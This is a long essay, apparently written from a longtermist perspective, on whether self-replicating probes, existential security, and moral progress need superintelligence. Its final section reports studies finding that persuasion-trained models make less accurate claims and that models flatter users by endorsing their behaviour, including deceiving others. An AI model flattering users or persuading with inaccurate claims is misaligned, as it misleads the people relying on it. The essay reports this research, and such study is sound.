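Earth's economy already achieves closure, meaning that it makes all its own tools, including computer chips and the machines that make them. People run it without superintelligence, so self-replication doesn't require superhuman minds, but the difficulty is fitting a self-replicating industry into a spaceship.

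Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, tried to design a small self-replicating probe with existing or near-term technology. The probe, which weighs about 70 kilograms, would print its mechanical parts, about 70 percent of its mass, from asteroid material. It would carry chips, sensors and solar cells from Earth for every copy it would make. Launching one such probe would become cheaper than launching ordinary probes after about 17 copies. They thought people could build it within ten years, but it couldn't leave the solar system, because it runs on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium for a reactor.

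For settling another star, 70 percent isn't nearly enough, and even 99 percent would cause trouble. If a 500-ton factory needed 1 percent of its mass from home, each copy would require five tons of imported chips and other parts. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, and the original ship would have to carry more than 5,000 tons of these parts. Once they ran out, growth would stop until another ship arrived.

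One solution is to use simpler parts. In *Building Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, Ellery suggests that a 3D printer could make almost any machine if it could print electric motors and vacuum tubes from lunar materials. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes him as saying that his group has printed electric motors and identified a way to print neural network circuits. In the laboratory, his group has also turned simulated lunar soil into aluminum wire for 3D printing, as he reports in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (2025), but a factory would need many other materials.

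Simple parts make it harder to run advanced AI, though. A computer made of vacuum tubes would be enormous and slow compared with one made of modern chips. Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe with about as much computing power as a human brain would weigh 260 tons in the 2050s. The computer would account for 40 tons, solar cells for 100, heat radiators for another 100, and other equipment for the rest. This assumes that computing power per kilogram rises 100,000-fold by 2050. But the estimate could be far too high, since a human brain runs on so little power.

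Armstrong and Sandberg say that storing the data for a replicator's AI and blueprints would take no more than a few grams, but running the AI also takes power and cooling. A probe could start with a modest computer and keep a more capable AI in storage until its factory could make better chips. Still, the more intelligence the factory needs, the more it depends on the parts that are hardest to make. This favors probes that can work with fairly simple AI.

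Superintelligence might help at the design stage, perhaps by inventing a very compact chip factory. But human engineers could work on the same problem on the Moon, where spare parts from Earth would arrive in days and it wouldn't matter much if the first twenty designs failed. Superintelligence therefore looks necessary only for finishing this task sooner.

### Errors, wear and repair

If each copy of a factory had a 0.1 percent chance of an undetected serious fault, and every later copy inherited it, only 37 percent of the factories would be sound after 1,000 generations, which is about how many Barlow's plan needs to cross the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes directly to distant targets, so two or three generations would be enough, and more than 99 percent of the factories would be sound.

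Better copying would also help. Suppose a probe carries three copies of its blueprints, and radiation has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging any given character in each copy. If the probe uses the version of each character that at least two copies share, it will get a given character wrong at most about three times in a trillion. Ellery also suggests limiting how many generations a line of probes can produce, much as most human cells can divide only a limited number of times.

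Even with perfect blueprints, machines can get worse with each generation, because a worn tool makes slightly worse parts, including the parts of the next tool. Ellery proposes precise measurement and calibration to address this. A factory could check its rulers against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star.

During the flight, a probe would have nothing to mine, so it would have to carry spare parts or material for making them. Cosmic rays would also damage its circuits, and Hein and Baxter say that researchers have neglected how to protect the AI from this damage. After arrival, the probe could still get help from home, but slowly. In Barlow's plan, the first settlements are close enough to receive new instructions within about 20 years. Every century they would ask Earth whether to continue, and if nobody answered for 1,000 years, they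 would tell all the probes to stop building new ones.

No other civilization seems to have settled the stars, which is a reason to doubt that it can be done. Centauri Dreams describes a 2026 calculation by the astronomer David Kipping, who assumed that probes spread at 10 percent of light speed. If a civilization in even one of every 240,000 galaxies had launched such probes, they would have filled about half the universe by now. Perhaps civilizations are extremely rare, or never want to do this, or self-replicating probes don't work for a reason that no calculation has included. The apparent absence of probes is little evidence that they require superintelligence, unless hardly any civilization ever builds one.

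### Who would live there?

Filling the galaxy with automated factories would be a great achievement for science, since the probes could report on billions of planets. But people who hope to settle the stars usually want somebody to live there. Unless the machines were conscious or their data mattered enormously, sending them alone would achieve little of the value that longtermists expect from space.

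Living crews are the most obvious settlers, but they need the heaviest ships. Hein and Baxter estimate the mass needed at about 100 tons per person, so a ship for 1,000 people would weigh 100,000 tons. Launching it at 1 percent of light speed would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 1.6 years, including the energy to launch the fuel for stopping. The ship couldn't use an ordinary coil launcher, because reaching that speed at an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity would require a launcher about 460 million kilometers long, three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser could push the ship without such a structure.

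With today's lifespans, the original crew would die during the 420-year journey, and their descendants would arrive instead. If medicine could stop aging and each crew member's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about three quarters of the original crew would survive the journey. The crew would also face a version of the closure problem, because 1,000 people can't master every skill in a modern economy. AI of roughly expert ability could supply much of the missing knowledge.

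Skeptics doubt that people could live in space for that long. In their 2023 book *A City on Mars*, Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that nobody knows whether people can safely have children away from Earth, and that research on sealed ecosystems is far behind what settlers would need. In the best-known experiment, Biosphere 2, eight people spent two years in a sealed complex in Arizona in the early 1990s, and oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. A starship would need a much more reliable system that lasted two hundred times as long. Commenters on Centauri Dreams also object that no economy would pay for a one-way trip with no financial return. But people have paid for cathedrals and missions without expecting a profit, and some might pay to protect humanity from extinction.

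Self-replicating probes could reduce the danger by going first. Ellery proposes that they survey the destination before any crew leaves and build habitats there. The same machines could make the crew's ship more cheaply and repair it on the way.

Frozen embryos would weigh almost nothing, but somebody would have to raise the children. Hein and Baxter are doubtful about a proposal to use androids as parents. Scientists don't fully understand what children need from other people, or how they acquire the microbes they need to be healthy. The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall has predicted that children who grew up without adults would develop pathologically and die out. Raising a child doesn't take superhuman intelligence, since ordinary parents manage it, but testing whether machines can do it would require experimenting on children. A small adult crew could avoid this problem by bringing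 embryos and raising the children.

Brain emulations would be much easier to transport. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom standing for 0 and 1, could store emulations of everyone in Britain. Once a probe had built a receiver and enough computers, emulated people could travel as radio signals, reaching the nearest star in 4.2 years. But someone who doubts that emulations are conscious would see a settlement of emulations as no better than an empty one.

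People could learn a lot about how living crews would fare on a starship without leaving the solar system. If communities lived well in sealed habitats near Earth for several centuries, sending a crew to another star would be much less risky. If they kept failing, a superintelligence might design better life support, but it couldn't change what a human body needs. Settlers might then have to change their bodies or become emulations, even if a superintelligence designed the ship.

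## Can humanity become lastingly safe without superintelligence?

Human researchers might need centuries to end aging or settle another star system, and they can finish only if civilization lasts that long. Ord calls the safety this requires existential security, which he describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in Aird 2020, *What is existential security?*).

### How low does the risk have to be?

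If r is the risk of existential catastrophe in each century, humanity's chance of getting through n centuries is

(1 − r)^n

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would have even odds of lasting only about 380 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14,400 per century, or about 2,400 times lower.

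| Risk per century | Time with even odds of survival | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 380 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 6,900 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 690,000 years | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.9 million years | 90% |

Any constant risk per century, however small, makes existential catastrophe certain eventually. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite number. If the risk started at 1 in 6 and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it fell by 10 percent every century instead, the chance would be about 17 percent. If it fell to 1 in 12 in the second century, 1 in 18 in the third, and so on, humanity would have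 a 19 percent chance of lasting a million years, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

Continuing to lower existential risk century after century might not require increasing effort. *What is existential security?* points out that knowledge and institutions from one century can still protect people in the next. New dangers may also stop appearing once a civilization has invented nearly everything it can.

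### Natural risk and risk from technology

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the maximum risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease, based on how long humanity has survived. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, and the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests it is below 1 in 870,000.

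Only a species that survived could do this calculation, so humanity's long survival might just be luck. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if natural risk were very high, most of the lucky species that developed science would have done so early, and would look back on a short history. In their simplest model, this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe if a species always needed nearly 200,000 years to develop science, but they consider such a fixed schedule implausible.

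Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity even odds of surviving for almost 700,000 years. Human scientists would have plenty of time to learn to deflect asteroids or prepare for volcanic winters. If nature were the only danger, humanity would hardly need superintelligence for safety.

But a long record of surviving natural dangers is not evidence that we will survive nuclear or biological weapons, which our ancestors never faced. Discussing his book in *The precipice*, Ord said he thought the risk had only increased since the invention of nuclear weapons. His estimate of one in six also includes AI, which he considers a large part of the risk. If AI accounted for three fifths of it, a civilization that was certain never to build dangerous AI would face a risk of about 1 in 15 per century and have even odds of lasting about 1,000 years. No civilization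 could be completely certain of that, because a ban on superintelligence would have to hold in every century.

### What if some inventions are too dangerous?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

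He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the US government had closed every physics department, some of the physicists would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some.

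The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve its most serious cooperation problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

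Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if technology never caused an existential catastrophe. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

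Lone attackers are only one possible source of danger. If a weapon gave a large advantage to whichever country struck first, two governments that both wanted peace might still go to war. A profitable industrial process might do a little damage when one person used it but ruin the world when billions did. Scientists might also cause a disaster by accident. These dangers need different protections. Better policing within countries, for example, would do little to prevent a war between them.

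Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. If devastation might take anywhere from one attacker to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would lower its chance by only about 6 percentage points. Bostrom thinks general protection requires extremely effective policing and a strong form of global government.

His most extreme example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon," in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings as they come in, and human officers look at anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The AI would have to recognize suspicious behavior, but it wouldn't have to be better than experts at nearly everything. So even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it doesn't follow that humanity needs superintelligence.

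Politics is a greater obstacle than technology. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without getting rid of their weapons, although disarmament would have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. A biological discovery might give governments only days to respond, so the surveillance system would have to exist already, and a tyrant could use it. Bostrom admits that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If nobody could ever remove such a government, it could be an existential catastrophe in itself.

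### Will the dangerous period end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilizations might pass through a "time of perils," when they can destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control that power. Those that survived would be relatively safe. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this optimism needs more support. People think the risk is high today because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Unless something else changes, one might expect the risk to rise.

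A safe future is also worth much less if it starts late. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity's chance of surviving is 64 percent for two centuries, 11 percent for ten, and about 1 percent for twenty. If the risk stays at 20 percent forever, humanity can expect only about four more centuries.

Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's existential risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 percent per century, the cut is worth 16 extra centuries of human life. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century.

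Thorstad considers whether wisdom, economic growth or space settlement could end the dangerous period soon, and finds the arguments for each inconclusive. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end it, because that would raise too many questions for one paper. His criticism could therefore strengthen the case for superintelligence by weakening the main alternatives. But it could also lead someone to doubt that today's risk is as high as Ord thinks, and if the risk is already low, humanity has much less need of superintelligence to make it safe.

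### What could superintelligence add?

A superintelligence might discover dangerous technologies before anyone else and prepare defenses. It might design a vaccine within hours of detecting a new virus, or find treaty terms that every government would accept and could verify. It might also keep doing this for millions of years while keeping the same purpose.

Superhuman ability would matter most in defense, as in the case of hostile aliens. If an attacker's AI can design new viruses faster than the defender's AI can design vaccines, a vaccine that would have been ready a year later is too late. Superhuman ability matters less if nobody is allowed to have such an AI. Some dangers may also have no good defense. Bostrom allows that destruction could have the advantage over defense even at technological maturity. A superintelligence would then have to stop attacks before they happen, as a human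 police force would.

Cooperation between governments often fails because they have reasons to cheat, and a cleverer negotiator wouldn't necessarily change those reasons. A superintelligence could do more by enforcing an agreement, but it would need power over governments as well as intelligence.

AI's most distinctive advantage may be endurance. No human institution has lasted even 10,000 years, so nobody has evidence that one could keep the risk near 1 in 14,400 per century for a million years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report that AI could make institutions far more stable. An institution run by AI could protect its original aims by comparing several copies of them, and it could replace any system that had drifted. They thought such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years.

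Their argument is about AGI, which need not be superintelligent. But AI that policed the whole world would probably run as a great many copies, which together might be a collective superintelligence. A civilization that forbade such collectives might therefore also have to do without the most stable institutions.

Stability also preserves mistakes. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the events that are fairly likely in our lifetimes and could affect the future for an extremely long time. Suppose creating such an institution carried a 10 percent chance of locking in a terrible regime. That might be worth accepting for a civilization that faced a one-in-six risk every century, but it would not be for one that had already cut its risk to 1 in 1,000 and expected to cut it further.

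The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, raises a more basic objection. He thinks that if science continues under today's institutions, people will probably discover "recipes for ruin," cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner. Even a perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday cult. So superintelligence makes humanity safer only if defenses improve faster than the means of attack, or if whoever controls it keeps it away from people who would misuse it.

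### Narrow defenses and wiser institutions

Governments could protect people against particular dangers without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for researchers, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous viruses. Funders could also speed up protective work, such as disease monitoring and better air filters, while slowing the most dangerous research, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development.

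The order of inventions also matters. Nielsen notes that a virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. But he worries about recipes for ruin that would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, perhaps including tiny machines that copy themselves. Good air filters wouldn't stop those, and narrow defenses in general work best against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

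Wiser institutions would offer more general protection. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united, much as people do when they grow up. Thorstad replies that Ord gives little reason to expect this to happen quickly or to reduce the risk enough. Even if unity made the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's people care about everybody instead of only its own citizens, it would give existential risk at most twenty times as much weight as before. For China or India, each with more than 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

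Suppose, generously, that this also made the risk twenty times lower. It would fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120 per century, which is still far too high for humanity to be likely to last a million years. But humanity would now have even odds of surviving about 8,300 years instead of 380. People could use that time to find the next improvement, so no single reform would have to keep humanity safe for a million years. As with de Grey's escape velocity for aging, they would only need to keep reducing the risk fast enough. However, institutions can also get worse, and over thousands of years one bad century might be enough to end civilization.

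### Spreading through space

An asteroid that destroyed life on Earth wouldn't harm people on Mars if their settlement could survive without supplies from Earth. Sagan therefore thought that every surviving civilization would have to settle space. But natural disasters make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few people on Mars could stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. He also thinks that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a virus could probably send it to Mars too.

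Distance helps more if the settlements are around other stars, since even a message takes years to arrive. If ten settlements each had an independent one-in-six risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 60 million. But suppose 1 percent of each settlement's risk came from threats that could reach all of them, such as hostile self-replicating probes. That shared risk would be 1 in 600 per century, which alone would give the civilization a 50 percent chance of ending within about 42,000 years.

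Settlements could also fight one another. Reaching other stars would probably take centuries at least, so humanity would first have to survive the dangerous period on Earth.

### Can economic growth buy safety?

Richer societies can afford to spend more on protection. In a 2020 model described by Thorstad, the economist Aschenbrenner assumes that

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is how much the economy produces for consumption, and H is how much it produces for safety. ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety spending lowers it, and δ is a constant. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should shift spending toward safety. Existential risk could then rise for a while and later fall toward zero, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

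If ε and β are both 1, and the economy grows tenfold while safety's share of it rises from 1 to 10 percent, the risk falls to one eleventh of its earlier level. If ε is 2 instead, the same change lowers the risk by only about 17 percent. Nobody has measured ε or β for existential risk. Aschenbrenner admits that if the effect of scale is large enough and returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that his main result depends on assuming that safety research reduces the risk exponentially and fast.

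Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them toward it. And countries may spend too little on safety even when they can afford more, because each benefits from what the others spend. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may fear this however rich they are.

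*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives another reason to welcome growth: a faster-growing civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The 2025 version argues that if a risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe, and the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero. If so, the stagnation that Jones fears from a shrinking population would be dangerous as well as disappointing. But growth could come from better institutions or from AI short of superintelligence.

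Whether speed helps depends on the kind of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, such as having thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch, and it accumulates over time. A transition risk comes from making a particular change, such as introducing a powerful new technology. In an interview with Ord, Fitch says that state risks should be dealt with as fast as possible and that transition risks need sustainable management.

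Suppose humanity has 100 dangerous inventions ahead of it, and each has a 1 percent chance of destroying civilization as soon as somebody makes it. Humanity's chance of surviving them all is 37 percent, whether they arrive over a century or over a thousand years. If each invention instead creates a small yearly risk until somebody finds a defense, doubling the speed of research halves the time humanity is exposed to that risk.

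### When would launching superintelligence be worth the risk?

Launching a superintelligence carries a transition risk but might end many state risks. To weigh these in a simple model, let S be the chance that civilization survives until a given year without superintelligence, and p the chance that a superintelligence launched that year would be safe. If a safe superintelligence ends all other existential risk, humanity's chance of success is S × p.

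Waiting another year lowers S, because something else might destroy civilization, but raises p, because safety research continues. The best time to launch is when

yearly increase in p ÷ p = h

where h is the yearly background risk. In other words, people should wait while the chance of a safe launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the risk of losing civilization in the meantime.

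If h is constant and safety research reduces the chance of a failed launch at a steady rate k, the best time to launch is when that chance has fallen to h/(h + k). The table assumes that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of failure.

| Background risk per year (h) | Reduction in launch risk per year (k) | Launch risk to accept | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
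| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 170 years | 77% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None | 50% |

Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe per century equals a background risk of about 0.18 percent a year. At that level, if safety research is fast, humanity should wait to launch superintelligence until the risk from launching it is below 2 percent. If safety research is slow, humanity gains much less by waiting.

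With a constant background risk, launching superintelligence eventually is always the better choice in the model, however dangerous it is, because civilization is otherwise certain to end. This assumes that nothing else can reduce the background risk, and the case for launching weakens if something can. If people could halve the risk every century, starting from one in six, they would have about a 70 percent chance of surviving forever without superintelligence. Launching it today would then make them safer only if it had a better than 70 percent chance of going well. After three centuries, a civilization that had survived would have a 96 percent chance of surviving from then on, and superintelligence would have to be safer than that.

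An individual government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, perhaps by a rival, could reasonably launch superintelligence at a 9 percent risk of failure, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is 1 percent. Publishing a new safety technique might tempt such a government to launch sooner. But if the technique cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, the earlier launch would be safer in this model, because the government would otherwise have launched at 9 percent. Keeping the technique secret makes sense only if the delay gives other countries time to stop the launch or persuade the government to wait.

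## Does moral progress need minds better than ours?

A civilization could last a million years and do something terrible the whole time. Aristotle thought about ethics as carefully as anyone of his time, yet he defended slavery. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people today are very likely still making at least one grave moral mistake. If humans can't see such a mistake no matter how long they look, it may take a better mind to find it.

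Moral errors can also last because people know a practice is wrong but do not care enough to stop it, or because they want to stop it but lack the power. A better reasoner helps most when nobody has noticed that the practice is wrong.

### Asking what wiser people would want

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit," meaning wherever moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He later compared the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because he thought they were barely able to do philosophy at all.

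If he is right, programmers who wrote their own moral views into a superintelligence would preserve their own mistakes. Bostrom's 2014 book therefore discusses "indirect normativity," in which designers specify how the AI should find out what to value, rather than specifying the values themselves. The AI might, for example, try to work out what people would want if they were better informed.

The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed applying this idea to all of humanity. An AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together." It would act where those wishes agreed. He hoped this would reveal present-day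 practices that our descendants will see as we see slavery.

The AI would also have to judge how far to trust its estimate. Yudkowsky named three problems:

- **Spread:** the AI can't predict what somebody would want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance:** the conclusion is hard to explain to the person as they are now, and at the extreme they would find it incomprehensible.

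The more of these the AI found, the less it should do, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to estimate, it should shut down safely. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so the AI wouldn't simply count votes. Yudkowsky admitted that some of the remaining problems might be impossible to solve or badly defined.

In this plan, a superintelligence predicts what people would conclude for themselves under better conditions. If people could create those conditions, perhaps with some enhancement, they would need superintelligence only to get the answer sooner.

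### Ten thousand years of discussion

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill propose that people do much of this work themselves, in what they call the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description of it as a time after humanity has reached existential security, when people can consider possible futures without hurrying. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years. If humanity loses one part in five billion of its potential with each year of delay, as *The Precipice* estimates, it would lose one part in 500,000 over 10,000 years of delay. Ord guesses that a few centuries might be enough before the first irreversible decisions, and he expects ordinary life to continue in the meantime.

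The long reflection could include better minds. MacAskill expected the participants to be far more intelligent than people today, and he would welcome arguments from AI. But he thought people should make the judgments themselves, at least at first. He considered it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and do it, because that would close off other options.

A long reflection would be difficult because every powerful group would have to avoid irreversible actions for centuries, and somebody would have to stop any group that refused. The discussion might also resemble today's politics, with people defending their own side. A civilization patient enough to organize a long reflection well has probably already escaped the worst futures.

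In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia," a society that can guide itself toward a near-best future without yet knowing what that future would be. Such a society would have very low existential risk, allow people with many different moral views to flourish, and make important decisions after careful thought.

### What ended slavery?

Yudkowsky describes slavery as something that once seemed normal and harmless, but Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of British abolition, thinks people knew it was wrong. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says it takes little moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that almost every ethical tradition has called slavery "against nature" in some form. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British slave merchants while the British blamed American plantation owners,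 so both sides evidently saw something wrong with slavery. Yet very little changed at first. Brown compares this to eating meat today, which he says people do despite knowing it is cruel.

Reasoning did contribute. One old justification held that slaves were prisoners from just wars whose captors had spared their lives, and eighteenth-century critics made it look ridiculous. But some people felt no guilt until others challenged them. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He came to look back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Greater intelligence might only have helped him find better excuses. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses his life to introduce her argument that social movements can change moral norms.

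Power mattered as well. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) studied about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery and the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. Places that industrialized more sent more petitions. Industrialists were becoming powerful, and few depended on slavery for income. Among members of Parliament around 1833, 30 percent of those with merchant interests and 15 percent of the gentry had links to slave ownership, but only one manufacturer did.

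Financial interest can't be the whole explanation. Only 7 percent of members with noble titles had such financial links, yet if anything, they supported abolition less than the merchants did. Industrialists also talked more about harm and fairness, even in speeches on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both values and economic interests drove the change.

Historians also disagree about whether slavery was bound to end. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that MacAskill agrees with those who think mass opposition to it was not inevitable. 80,000 Hours, summarizing Brown's case, points out that many civilizations had slavery but only one produced a lasting movement against it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if industrialization tends to cause abolition, the first industrial country would still have had the first movement and would have influenced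 other countries before they could develop their own. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

If Brown is right, time alone doesn't guarantee moral progress, and a long reflection could last 10,000 years without correcting an error that everyone found convenient. But a superintelligence that only gave advice might not have helped much in 1770, because many people already knew that slavery was wrong.

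Abolition can't show that humans can find all their moral errors, because an error that no human could see would never appear in a history of moral progress. The errors humans are most likely to miss involve victims who can't protest. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, for example, and companies might someday create digital minds that sincerely enjoy serving people. Many people already suspect that factory farming is wrong, so the main obstacle to ending it is probably a lack of motivation. It is much harder to say whether anyone wrongs a contented digital servant, and better reasoning might help considerably with that question.

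### Would better reasoners agree?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with superintelligent advisers would come to agree on what is good and want to pursue it. People agree today about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires can both support curing malaria. With enough technology, though, the first might want to fill the future with undifferentiated bliss, which would leave hardly any desires to satisfy.

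Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to remove many factual mistakes and errors of logic, but they think moral disagreement would survive whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so alien that people would refuse to act on them. People might even avoid learning them, for fear of then wanting to act on them. If there are no such truths, what is right for each person may depend on what they would want after ideal reflection, and there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to agree. Even two people who wanted to maximize happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

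People might become more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. Much richer people might also want new things, such as galaxies to own as collector's items.

This pessimism depends on a demanding standard for a good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would have most of the possible value, partly because many things have to go right at once. If good futures can take many forms, reaching one requires much less agreement. For example, people can unite to abolish slavery without agreeing about which experiences are best.

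### Trading between moral views

People who disagree can still make deals. Suppose most people want a pleasant and familiar kind of society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. In Forethought's example, the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's highest estimate of the number within reach was 4.1 billion, so both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals and might make contracts that nobody could break.

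Trade works much less well if both groups always want more resources and neither values what the other would do with them. An even split then gives each group half of what it wants. A group that starts with 1 percent of the resources may end up with little more than 1 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would make up about a tenth of the people who always want more resources.

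Threats could also ruin the bargain. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Suppose 5 percent of all resources went into carrying out threats, and a given amount of resources could create equal amounts of suffering or happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the future would be worth 95 − 50 = 45 percent of its potential. If suffering counts four times as much, the future would be worth 75 percent. MacAskill estimates that the right weight is between four and ten.

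He once thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1 percent of what it could be. Arguments about trade and compromise helped persuade him to raise this to between 5 and 10 percent. A world with only a few powerful people would be less likely to achieve even that, because there might be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. Superintelligence could make moral trade much easier, but human institutions would determine who could take part.

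### How AI affects people's views now

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested a language model as a mediator. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on political questions, and the model wrote a statement intended to win everyone's support, then revised it in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement. But agreement isn't the same as moral progress, since a group of British merchants in 1750 might have agreed on a statement defending the slave trade.

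AI can also correct factual mistakes. The same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Similar conversations might settle moral disputes that rest on factual mistakes.

People already rate AI's moral advice highly. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

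Persuasive advice can still be bad. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behavior about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, and they rated its answers as better.

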